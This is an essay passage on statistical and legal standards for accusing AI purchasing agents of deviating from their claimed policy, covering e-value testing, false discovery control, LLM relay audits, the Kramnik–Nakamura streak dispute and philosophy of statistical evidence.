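In the proof, each honest agent among the *S* accused adds 1/*S* to the share of false accusations. Its e-value is at least *K*/(0.05 × *S*), so 1/*S* is at most 0.05/*K* times its e-value. The share of false accusations is therefore at most 0.05/*K* times the sum of all the honest agents' e-values. There are at most *K* honest agents, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most 5%. This holds even if the agents are not independent, because expected values add up either way.

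The auditor may also shorten the list of accused agents for her own reasons, as long as every agent left on it meets the threshold for the shorter list. If she accuses only 50 agents, each needs an e-value of at least 4,000. Ramdas and colleagues note that she could not do this with p-values.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often achieves an FDR far below its target, which means that it loses power and misses deviations it could have caught.

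The guarantee also needs an accurate reference policy. Wang and Ramdas show that if the honest agents' expected e-values are slightly above 1, the FDR limit rises in proportion. A small error in the reference policy compounds over many orders. If honest agents actually choose X 2.02% of the time, their expected likelihood ratio after 470 orders is about 1.15, and the limit rises from 5% to 5.8%. If they choose it 2.5% of the time, the expected ratio is about 36, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

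### Copies of one model

Agents in a fleet are rarely independent. Copies of one model react the same way to a price cut or a software update, and any error in a shared reference policy affects all their results. Wang and Ramdas give the similar example of traders who keep changing their strategies in response to the same market. Useful p-values for their skill are hard to calculate, but multiplying a trader's monthly returns gives a valid e-value.

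A procedure with a valid FDR guarantee can still accuse every honest agent in a fleet at once. If 10,000 honest copies share their random numbers and receive the same orders, they always make identical choices, so their e-values are all equal. The e-value threshold for accusing the whole fleet is then only 10,000/(0.05 × 10,000) = 20. The auditor could have a 5% chance of accusing all 10,000 agents and a 95% chance of accusing none. The expected share of accusations that are false would be 5%, which satisfies the guarantee.

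She can avoid this by testing the shared policy once. The average of the copies' e-values is always a valid e-value for the group. If the copies sample independently, she can instead multiply their likelihood ratios, which is much more powerful. Ten copies with 39 orders each then provide as much evidence as one agent with 390. The verdict applies only to the shared policy, so the test would miss a deviation that one customer's settings caused in a single copy.

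### Agents that arrive over time

An auditor who must judge agents as operators launch them cannot sort the whole fleet first. *Online* methods set each agent's limit using only the results so far. In *alpha-investing*, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, the auditor has a budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of the budget, and each accusation restores some.

A simple online rule for e-values follows from the proof of e-BH. Before she starts, the auditor gives every future agent a share of the 5% target, with the shares adding up to 1. She accuses an agent if its e-value is at least

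1/(0.05 × the agent's share × (1 + number already accused)).

With equal shares for 10,000 agents, the first accusation requires an e-value of 200,000, as under Bonferroni's correction. After 94 accusations, the next requires only 2,100. Agents that arrive early therefore get more protection than later ones. If the sequence has no end, the shares have to shrink towards zero, and the required e-value rises again unless accusations accumulate fast enough to offset this.

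If the fleet is fixed and only the orders keep arriving, e-BH itself is enough. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) applies it to running measures of evidence. The auditor can recalculate the list every day, and Ramdas and colleagues note that the FDR guarantee holds whenever she decides to stop. The guarantee requires her bets on each agent to be fair given everything she has seen, including the other agents' logs. It covers the list at the moment she stops, but not every agent that has ever appeared on it, so until she stops, a place on the list is only grounds for suspicion.

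### Combining several tests of one service

Correcting for several tests of one agent is a separate problem from correcting for many agents. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the first problem in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, an audit of relays, which resell access to language models. They ask a trusted copy of the claimed model five simple multiple-choice questions, 1,000 times each. They then ask the relay each question 50 times and compare the frequencies of the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test, which gives a p-value for each question.

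The five p-values may be dependent, because the requests can share routing and server conditions. To combine them, the audit converts each p-value *p* into tan(π × (0.5 − *p*)), averages the results, and converts the average back into a p-value. This *Cauchy combination test* gives most weight to the strongest evidence, since a p-value of 0.001 becomes 318 while one of 0.4 becomes only 0.3. For p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value is about 0.005, almost the same as Bonferroni's correction would give.

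The researchers tested 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the audit made the right decision over 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

The audit's 5% error rate applies to a single relay, so an auditor who tested 1,000 honest relays would flag about 50. A stricter threshold would reduce these false accusations, but the audit raises any p-value below 0.0001 to that figure, so the combined p-value can't be smaller. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% target by the number of relays, so in a fleet of more than 500 the threshold falls below 0.0001 and the audit can never flag a relay. Every audit of the same model also reuses the same stored answers, so a chance error in them affects many relays at once.

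No correction can help if honest relays do not fit the null hypothesis. When Miao and colleagues kept the model DeepSeek Flash but added an instruction such as "answer in JSON format" or "answer directly", the audit rejected it at least 99% of the time. If a thousand relays each added such an instruction, nearly all would fail the audit, although none had replaced the model.

### A streak picked out afterwards

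In November 2023, the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned a run of 46 games on Chess.com in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, calculated from the players' ratings that Nakamura had about a 1 in 521 chance of doing at least this well in those 46 games. But Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site, so Kramnik could have picked out many other runs.

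The site's chief executive had asked Rosenthal for an independent analysis, and he took no payment for it. He simulated Nakamura's entire record 10,000 times. The least likely streak in the real record had a probability of about 1 in 6,943, and 45% of the simulated records contained a streak at least that unlikely. The disputed streak was only the eleventh least likely in the real record. Rosenthal reached the same conclusion when he repeated the analysis with a single time limit, or with probabilities fitted to other players' games.

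The analysis takes the ratings as given, but Rosenthal points out that a consistent cheater would have a higher rating, which would make long streaks look normal. His result removes the streak as evidence of cheating but does not test for cheating by other means. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had cherry-picked the 46 games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) put the probability that Nakamura did not cheat at 99.6%, but they reject his objection. They argue that it violates the *likelihood principle*, by which evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. However, the principle doesn't justify ignoring the other 57,375 games. An investigator can leave them out if her hypothesis is that Nakamura cheated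 in exactly these 46, because the other games are then equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true. But she must then account for the selection in her prior, by dividing the probability of a single bout of cheating among the more than 57,000 places where such a run could begin.

A monitor based on an e-process avoids the problem by counting every game. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, such a monitor never flagged a simulated honest player modelled on Nakamura in 400 runs of 46 games each. These runs were short, so the guarantee for a whole career comes from a theorem, and that guarantee covers only one player. Chess.com's *Regarding Recent Accusations* reports that the site closed 54,398 accounts in October 2023. If 0.1% of those closures were mistaken, about 54 honest players lost their accounts.

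In FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a disciplinary panel of the international chess federation banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, mainly over his public statements about several players. Kramnik said that he had asked for investigations without accusing anyone, and that the federation's experts had misdescribed his method. The panel agreed that the experts had not proved the method unreliable, since he had not fully disclosed it. But a majority held that his analysis could at most justify a private inquiry, while the chairman argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation. Kramnik has since appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, according to Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026).

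### Confirming a flag on fresh data

The operator of an honest agent may reject any FDR target. With a target of 5% and 95 accusations, the auditor accepts in advance that up to about five of the accused are expected to be honest. When more agents deviate, the same target lets her accuse more honest ones, up to about 47 if she makes 950 accusations.

She can answer this objection by treating the list as a set of suspicions and testing every agent on it again, using only new orders. If five of the 95 are honest and she uses an α of 0.001, the chance that she accuses any of the five in the second test is at most 0.5%. She would still catch about 86 of the 90 deviating agents, after an average of about 390 more orders each.

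If she fixed her hypothesis before the first test, Wang and Ramdas note that she can multiply the old e-value by the new one, provided the new one is still valid given the earlier results. An agent that joined the list with an e-value of 2,100 needs a further factor of about 95 to reach the 200,000 that Bonferroni's correction requires, which takes about 280 more orders. But if she noticed the pattern in the old log, she has to start again from an e-value of 1.

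New orders don't correct a faulty reference policy, so she should check her copy before the second test.

In the chess dispute, games played after the disputed run provided a check of this kind. Rosenthal separately examined the 2,312 games that Nakamura played at the most common time limit between January and July 2024. He compared each of the ten least likely streaks with the streak of the same rank in simulated records. At every rank, more than 40% of the simulated streaks were at least as unlikely as the real one.

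## How strong must the evidence be, given the costs of error?

An auditor who is 91% sure that an agent deviated must still decide whether that is enough to accuse it. The answer depends on how harmful a false accusation would be compared with a missed deviation.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent deviated, given all the evidence. If the auditor accuses it, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false accusation. If she doesn't, her expected loss is *p* times the cost of a missed deviation. She should therefore accuse when

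*p*/(1 − *p*) > cost of a false accusation / cost of a missed deviation.

Suppose a false accusation would cost the operator $100,000 in lost customers, and a missed deviation would cost buyers $10,000 in overpriced packaging. An accusation is then justified only if the odds of deviation exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. With a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio has to exceed 10 × 99 = 990. If the agent chooses supplier X 5% of the time, reaching that ratio takes about 420 orders on average.

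The SPRT's limit of 950 falls just short of this. The weakest record that leads to an accusation in the fixed test has a ratio of 43, which would be enough only if a false accusation were less than half as bad as a missed deviation.

Both inputs are rough guesses, and the table shows the required likelihood ratio when either is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Base rate | Errors cost the same | False accusation costs 10 times as much | False accusation costs 100 times as much |
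|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 9,990 | 99,900 |

Raising the threshold tenfold takes about 140 more orders. If the auditor uses a threshold of 990 when the true base rate is one in ten, she wastes about 150 orders. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an agent that just reaches 990 is as likely to be honest as not, and accusing it has an expected cost of about $50,000, against $5,000 for letting it go. When orders are cheap, she should therefore err toward a higher threshold.

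### Blackstone's ratio and standards of proof

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Others have chosen different numbers. For example, Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, quotes a basketball coach who chose four. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that the principle became prominent largely because death was the only penalty for many crimes at the time, and that this history does not provide a compelling reason to follow it today.

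Blackstone's ten to one gives the 91% threshold if we read it as a ratio of costs. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, although many lawyers have assumed it would. The mix of errors also depends on how well the court tells the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

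The same is true of agents. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents deviate, and the auditor accuses at a likelihood ratio of 990. If her test misses 5% of deviating agents, it misses 50 and falsely accuses about 95 honest ones. That is almost two false accusations for every miss, whereas Blackstone preferred ten misses to one false accusation. If she clears agents so hastily that she misses half of the deviating ones, she misses 500 and falsely accuses about 50. This matches Blackstone's ratio, but only because her test is worse. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to aim for a particular ratio of errors.

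Courts express their standards in words, which some lawyers translate into probabilities. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) collects the evidence for the United States. Most civil cases require that liability be more likely than not. Federal judges in one survey put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% on average, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 90%. With a base rate of 1%, these standards correspond to likelihood ratios of 99, 297 and 891. The last figure is only a guide, since many courts discourage putting a number on reasonable doubt.

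Kaplow objects that a fixed probability threshold ignores the consequences of the verdict. A doctor would not use the same threshold for every treatment. A vaccine may be worth giving to someone with less than a one in 1,000 chance of catching the disease, while a dangerous experimental treatment may be a bad idea even for a patient who is 90% likely to die without it.

### A threshold for each response

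An auditor can take many actions short of a public accusation, and each has its own costs. The costs in this table are invented, and the last column assumes a base rate of 1%.

| Response | Harm if the agent is honest, compared with benefit if it deviates | Probability of deviation needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the agent more closely | 1 to 50 | 2% | 2 |
| Have a person approve each order to X | 1 to 5 | 17% | 20 |
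| Suspend the agent | 2 to 1 | 67% | 198 |
| Accuse it publicly | 10 to 1 | 91% | 990 |

One purchase from X, with its ratio of 2.5, is enough to justify closer monitoring.

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing, so they can mislead an auditor who has already acted. Suppose that suspension would cost an honest operator $10,000 and prevent $5,000 of harm by a deviating one, while human approval would cost $800 and prevent $4,000. If a person is already approving the orders, moving to suspension would cost an honest operator another $9,200 but prevent only another $1,000 of harm by a deviating one. The auditor then needs a likelihood ratio of about 910 to suspend the agent, nearly as much as for a public accusation.

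Teichman (2017) argues in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* that criminal courts also grade their responses, in practice giving defendants penalties in proportion to the probability that they deserve them, even without proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An auditor has a better reason to grade her responses if each mild one prevents some harm or produces some evidence. Requiring human approval of orders to X does both, whereas a small fine on every suspected operator only spreads the punishment over a larger number of honest operators.

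### When waiting is worth its cost

The threshold of 990 applies to an auditor who has to decide today. If she can keep watching, she should usually wait for more evidence. At odds of exactly 10 to 1, seeing one more order reduces her expected loss by about $270, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Suppose it costs $5 per order in monitoring and overpriced purchases. Evidence against a deviating agent grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, every 61 orders, which cost about $300. Minimising the total expected cost gives an approximate rule, which is to accuse when the odds of deviation exceed

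cost of a false accusation / cost of waiting for the evidence to grow by a factor of *e*.

Here that means odds of about 330 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of about 32,000. The higher threshold is worth its extra cost. If one of 100 agents deviates, a threshold of 990 gives each of the 99 honest agents up to a 1 in 990 chance of a false accusation, which costs $100,000, so the total expected cost is up to about $10,000. A threshold of 32,000 reduces that to about $300, while catching the deviating agent takes about 210 more orders and costs an extra $1,100.

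Mild responses make waiting cheaper. If a person approves each order to X, a deviating agent does little damage while the auditor gathers evidence.

Investigations also burden the innocent. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that it can therefore be right to drop the stronger of two cases. In his example, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should continue because its threshold is 1.8, while one with a ratio of 3.7 should end because its threshold is 5.6. The second threshold may be higher because the next step in that case is far more expensive. An auditor might likewise pursue a weak suspicion that one configuration file could settle, and drop a somewhat stronger one that would take months of interviews to investigate.

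### When the threshold changes behaviour

So far, we have treated the share of deviating agents as fixed. But operators who know the threshold will take it into account when a supplier offers them a commission. Kaplow argues that the best threshold for judging past conduct depends on how it changes what people do. A lower threshold increases *deterrence*, because people who commit harmful acts expect punishment more often. It also increases *chilling*, because people give up harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. For example, an honest operator might drop X from its list, even when X is cheapest, to avoid looking suspicious.

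In one of Kaplow's illustrations, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 each time. The expected penalty for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, which chills acts worth about 11 each. The overall effect depends on how many people are close to each margin. In the later article, Kaplow writes the resulting rule as a likelihood ratio test:

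likelihood ratio > (acts chilled × loss per chilled act) / (acts deterred × gain per deterred act).

The number of useful acts deterred and the number of harmful acts prevented are both measured for the same small rise in the probability of punishment. Suppose that raising honest operators' risk of accusation by one percentage point would drive 50 useful agents off the market, each worth $2,000, and that the same rise for deviating operators would prevent two commission deals, each doing $10,000 of net harm. The threshold is then (50 × $2,000)/(2 × $10,000) = $100,000/$20,000 = 5, far below 990.

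The base rate does not appear in this rule. If deterrence works almost perfectly, hardly any agents deviate, and nearly all accusations are false. Kaplow notes that a system with perfect deterrence and a few mistakes would have no correct findings of liability. If an auditor responded by giving up accusations, agents would soon make more commission deals. She should therefore be careful about raising her threshold whenever the base rate falls, since the current threshold may be keeping the rate low.

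A threshold of 5 would still be much too low for public accusations. Kaplow's basic rule treats the penalty as a fine, which transfers money without destroying it, but a public accusation can destroy a business. Counting this damage makes the base rate matter again, because the total depends on how many honest agents there are to accuse.

Kaplow points out that a higher threshold can increase the number of mistaken findings against the innocent, because more people then commit harmless acts that look suspicious and end up in court. He also concedes that the quantities in his rule are hard to measure, so the auditor can use the rule to see which way to adjust her threshold, but rarely to calculate one.

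### Punishing when nobody has deviated

Economists have studied an extreme case of this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price also varies with demand, so a low price may mean either that a firm cheated or that demand fell.

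In the model, whenever the price falls below a certain level, the firms stop cooperating for a fixed time and then start again. The prospect of this price war makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody cheats. Price wars still break out when demand is weak, even though every firm can work out that the others kept to the agreement. If the firms forgave low prices because they had worked out that nobody cheated, cheating would become profitable.

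A buyer and an operator who trade for years have the same problem. Suppose the commission from X is worth $1,000 to the operator per 100 orders, and the buyer suspends the agent if six or more of those orders go to X. An honest agent is suspended 1.5% of the time and a deviating one 38% of the time. The suspension must cost the operator at least $1,000/(0.384 − 0.015), or about $2,700, to make deviating unprofitable. An honest operator then loses an average of about $42 per 100 orders to undeserved suspensions.

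A milder penalty applied more often would be worse. If the buyer suspended the agent after four purchases from X, a penalty of about $1,700 would be enough, but the honest operator's average loss would rise to about $235, because four purchases distinguish honest from deviating agents less well than six. The economist David Pearce made the general point in a 1992 passage quoted in *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010).

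The buyer can reduce undeserved suspensions by using a *review strategy*, in which she adds up the results over many orders and punishes only if the total is bad enough. With the fixed test of 763 orders, a suspension costing about $8,000 would deter an operator that planned to deviate throughout, and an honest operator would lose only about $1 per 100 orders. But the operator can also see the count, so if only 12 of the first 700 orders went to X, it can send another dozen straight to X with little risk of reaching the threshold of 29.

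*Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) shows that long reviews can still sustain cooperation in which neither party could gain more than a small amount by breaking the agreement, if the relationship lasts long enough. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extends the approach to parties who value future income less than present income. Long reviews may have only a limited advantage over quicker responses. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that, under certain conditions, the inefficiency of review strategies shrinks at the same rate as that of strategies based on public signals as the parties become more patient.

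Some suspensions will be undeserved by design, so the buyer should not present a suspension as proof of deviation. She can write into the contract that 29 purchases from X in 763 orders lead to a suspension, whatever the cause. The threat of suspension deters only operators who want her future business, so it does little to stop one that is about to leave the market.

### Who decides what an error costs?

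An operator could object that nobody can agree on a cost ratio, because false accusations hurt operators while missed deviations hurt buyers and honest suppliers. The operator might consider a false accusation 100 times as bad as a missed deviation, while the buyer might consider them equally bad. With a base rate of 1%, the operator would demand a likelihood ratio of 9,900 and the buyer would demand 99.

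This disagreement matters less when there are plenty of orders. Collecting enough evidence to satisfy the operator instead of the buyer takes about 280 more orders on average from a 5% agent, and a person can approve orders to X in the meantime. The choice is much harder when the log is short or the agent could do serious harm soon.

Publishing the threshold in advance also helps, because few people know at that point which error will hurt them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Kaplow quotes, weighed citizens' risk of being wrongly convicted against their risk of becoming victims of a criminal whom a court wrongly acquitted. Similarly, a company that both sells agents and buys through them could be harmed by either a false accusation or a missed deviation.

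In *Trial by Mathematics*, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1971) opposed the general use of mathematical methods in trials, arguing that they conflict too much with other important values. But DeKay quotes him as saying that one would expect lawmakers, rather than jurors, to use a cost-based rule to set standards for the whole system. An auditor who likewise sets one threshold for all cases cannot adjust it for an operator she dislikes.

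*Appeals* lower the cost of a false accusation. Suppose a quick appeal clears nine out of ten wrongly accused operators and reduces their losses from $100,000 to $20,000. The average cost of a false accusation then falls to $28,000, and the required likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 280, if few deviating operators win their appeals. But the appeal must use new evidence, such as fresh orders or a check of the reference policy's accuracy, because repeating the same test on the same log would only confirm the accusation.

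Compensation reduces the need for full agreement on the costs of error. If the auditor must compensate operators for losses from her false accusations, she has a reason to weigh those losses when she sets her threshold. However, an operator must show that the accusation was false before it can collect, which may be difficult if the agent's choices were random. The prospect of paying $100,000 could also silence a small customer or a journalist with good evidence. An industry fund may therefore be a better source of compensation, although it would weaken the accuser's reason to be careful.

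## Can statistics alone justify an accusation?

Courts often refuse to find against someone on odds alone, so an auditor may need more than odds above a set threshold, such as 10 to 1, to justify accusing an agent. In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one and drove on. She didn't see whose bus it was, but Rapid Transit was the only company that ran a line on that street, so she sued it. A civil claim should succeed if it is more likely true than false, and hers probably was, but she lost. *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, quotes the state's highest court, which accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her claim but said this "was not enough."

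The case inspired a thought experiment about *naked statistical evidence*, which describes a group but does not connect any particular member to the wrong. Laurence Tribe imagined a bus hitting a colour-blind pedestrian in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) presents this example with two other well-known ones. In L. Jonathan Cohen's example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, so any spectator the organisers sue is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. In Charles Nesson's, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and prosecutors charge one of the 100 without knowing whether he took part.

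Most people think the defendant should win in all three cases, even though the prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. Yet they accept weaker evidence of other kinds. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares evidence that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses with testimony from a witness who is right 70% of the time when she identifies a bus as Blue Bus's. The risk of error is the same, but a court would normally rely on the testimony and not on the ownership figure.

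### Two accusations against an agent

Suppose an operator runs 100 purchasing agents for different customers, and investigators prove that the operator gave 95 of them a hidden instruction to favour supplier X. Nobody recorded which 95, and the log for one customer's agent is missing. That agent is 95% likely to have deviated.

A different operator's agent has a log that is 950 times more likely if the agent deviated than if it followed its claimed policy. If 1% of comparable agents deviate, the probability that this agent deviated is about 91%.

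The accusation against the agent without a log is more likely to be true than the 950-to-1 accusation, but it depends entirely on what other agents did and not on the accused agent's own orders. In that respect it resembles suing a random spectator at the rodeo. An auditor who wants to treat the two accusations differently needs a reason other than probability. Philosophers have proposed several for the courtroom cases, but how they apply to software is debatable.

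### Evidence with a causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses a taxi that causes an accident on a night when six in ten taxis belong to Red Cab. She suggests that people feel the lack of a causal connection between the evidence and the alleged fact in such cases. If a witness says the taxi looked red, a red taxi would explain his impression. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. The company's share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident. Thomson points out that the evidence in Betty Smith's case contained no statistics, only the fact that Rapid Transit had the sole franchise for the street. She thinks the court was looking for a causal connection.

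Her explanation of why this matters starts from what people do when they claim to know something:

1. Someone who says "I know this" invites others to rely on it.
2. If they could lose by relying on it, the speaker should be more or less sure of having something that guarantees the claim, so that it is not just luck if the claim is true. The more they could lose, the surer the speaker has to be.
3. Evidence with the right causal connection can provide such a guarantee, but a high probability alone cannot.

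Thomson imagines a man whose friend holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The man tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and the friend throws the tickets away. The friend can complain about being told this even if none of his tickets wins. A customer who stops using an operator because of what an auditor says relies on the auditor in the same way.

Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures are evidence about his case. By the same reasoning, the 950-to-1 log is individual evidence, because a hidden preference for X would explain the extra purchases.

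The agent without a log is harder to classify. If the operator edited each agent separately, the hidden lines in the other 95 neither caused nor resulted from anything in this one. But if all the operator's agents load one shared prompt, a hidden line in that prompt would explain both the other agents' purchases and this agent's deviation. "Most agents from this operator deviate" may therefore be gatecrasher evidence or much better evidence, depending on how the agents came to deviate.

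Smith objects that a causal condition gives the wrong answer when a witness lies about the colour of a bus. The colour did not cause her testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt her was still right to rely on it. Thomson could reply that the alleged fact only has to be one that would explain the evidence if it were true. However, deviation would also explain an honest agent's unlucky log, so meeting this weaker condition does not guarantee that the agent deviated.

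### Would the auditor have accused an honest agent too?

Enoch and colleagues begin with lotteries. You hold one ticket in a million, and the draw has taken place. You don't know that you lost, however good the odds. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the paper's occasional misprints leave the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. The difference, they argue, is *sensitivity*. Had you won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, but the odds would have been the same. Applied to the bus, the argument is:

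1. A finding is sensitive if the court would most probably not have made it had it been false.
2. If another company's bus had caused the harm, Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses, so a court relying on that figure would still have found against it.
3. A fairly reliable witness would probably not have named Blue Bus in that case.
4. So the finding based on the witness is sensitive, and the one based on market share is not.

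They don't think this alone should matter to the law. They ask whether you would rather your children lived under a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They oppose the use of naked statistics in court because of its effect on incentives. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure. Someone deciding whether to buy a ticket knows that he will be convicted either way, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

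The incentive argument applies differently to the two accusations against agents. An operator who removes the hidden line from an agent lowers that agent's chance of being accused under the SPRT from 95% to 0.1%. If the auditor relied on the group figure, removing the line from one agent would lower the figure from 95 in 100 to 94 in 100 and would not protect that agent from accusation. Unlike a single spectator, the operator could remove the line from all 95 agents, so accusations based on group figures would still give it some reason to do so. The argument is strongest where each customer configures its own agent and cannot influence the others. Enoch and colleagues also accept that incentives work differently for bus companies than for gatecrashers.

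Smith gives counterexamples in both directions. A witness who would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, because of a grudge, gives insensitive evidence, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge may properly rely on it. Now suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, only one of them paid, and the police stop one of them, Joe. If Joe stole his television on impulse, he would have gone home without one had he not stolen it, so the evidence against him is sensitive, but convicting him on it would still be wrong. More fundamentally, Smith objects that the court has to decide whether Joe is guilty before it can tell whether the evidence is sensitive. Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that their account can handle the counterexamples.

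An auditor can partly avoid this problem by calculating, before she sees the log, how often her test would accuse an honest agent. That rate does not depend on whether this agent is honest. A low false-accusation rate is therefore a kind of sensitivity that she can check in advance, provided her reference policy is correct.

### Could it just be chance?

Smith's own proposal is that evidence must do more than make guilt probable:

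1. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given the evidence, more explanation would be needed for the claim to be false than for it to be true.
2. A court should find against someone only if the whole of the evidence gives normic support to that finding.
3. If a witness names Blue Bus and is wrong, there has to be an explanation. Perhaps she lied, or another company's bus carried a Blue Bus logo.
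4. If Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses and another company's bus caused the harm, no special explanation is needed. It could just so happen.
5. So testimony can justify a finding against Blue Bus, and its market share cannot.

A court can apply this standard using only the evidence in front of it, and can also require a high probability. The standard also fits a Michigan case in which Hertz was liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, so some writers treat the case as an exception to courts' reluctance to rely on statistics. Smith disagrees, because a Hertz logo on a truck Hertz didn't own would need explaining.

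The difficult case is a DNA *cold hit*, in which police search a database for a crime scene sample and it matches somebody they had no other reason to suspect. Smith accepts that the match alone gives no normic support, since an innocent person's profile might match by chance. But some American courts allow convictions on this basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a Missouri judge who thought a match was enough to convict when the chance of another source was one in one quintillion, if the DNA's location, quantity and type ruled out casual contact. Smith leaves open whether such convictions are wrong or his standard is. Enoch and colleagues can more easily accept convictions based on cold hits, because if the suspect had not committed the crime, his DNA would probably not have been there. In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello argues that if cold hits fail Smith's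 test, virtually every other kind of trial evidence fails it too.

The 950-to-1 log is much like a cold hit. The accused agent produced it, but an honest agent could have produced the same log through an unusual run of choices, without anything going wrong, so normic support appears to fail. More orders don't change this. An agent that chooses X 5% of the time would take about 2,500 orders on average to build up odds of a quintillion to one, and an honest agent could still, in principle, have produced the same log by chance. On this reading, sampled choices alone could never justify an accusation unless one of them had zero probability under the claimed policy. An honest agent can't make such a choice by chance, so if the agent were honest, the log or the reference would have to be faulty.

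The log arguably does call for an explanation. People want to know why someone won the lottery if the winner is married to its president, but not if the winner is a stranger. Extra purchases from the one supplier rumoured to pay commissions seem similar. However, these results are suspicious because corruption would make them much more probable, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. If that is enough for normic support, then normic support is not independent of probability. Enoch and colleagues also doubt that the idea of calling for explanation is clear enough for the use Smith makes of it.

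An auditor can often satisfy both sides by combining the log with a different kind of evidence, such as a commission contract or a configuration file. Smith similarly allows DNA evidence to be decisive when police already suspect someone for independent reasons. If the configuration file contains a line favouring X, anyone who claims the agent never deviated has to explain how the line got there or why it had no effect.

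### Ruling out other possibilities

The philosophers Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner apply the idea that knowing something means ruling out the relevant alternatives. For Gardiner, legal proof must rule out the relevant possibilities of error but need not amount to knowledge. Moss requires knowledge, but what is known may be a probability. On her view, jurors in a civil case must be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must itself amount to knowledge. The possibility that another company's bus caused the harm is plainly relevant. Blue Bus's market share does not rule it out, but a witness can if there is no particular reason to distrust her.

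For the agent without a log, the relevant alternative is that it was one of the five that the operator left alone, and nothing rules this out. For the agent with the 950-to-1 log, the answer depends on what counts as ruling out chance. No log is enough if the evidence has to be incompatible with chance. If the evidence only has to make chance improbable enough, a high likelihood ratio can be enough, but the account then needs its own probability threshold.

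The approach is more useful for alternatives that more orders can't rule out, such as an outdated reference policy or a discount that the auditor never saw. Even a ratio of a quintillion to one between the 5% and 2% policies would not make either of these less likely, so she has to investigate them separately. The approach doesn't provide a rule for deciding which alternatives are relevant, and an operator's lawyer could probably list many.

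### The probabilists' replies

*Legal Probabilism* (Hedden and Colyvan, 2019) defends the view that legal standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Defenders of this view can reject the intuition that favors witnesses over statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions arguments that this preference is an unwarranted bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and that people may judge realistic cases differently from invented ones.

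Other probabilists accept the intuition and try to explain it. One explanation is that a plaintiff who offers only market shares has probably failed to look for better evidence, or is hiding it, which should lower the court's estimate that the defendant is liable. This explains the bus case but not the prisoner case, which stipulates that no other evidence exists. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who relies on an operator's reputation when she could have asked for the log.

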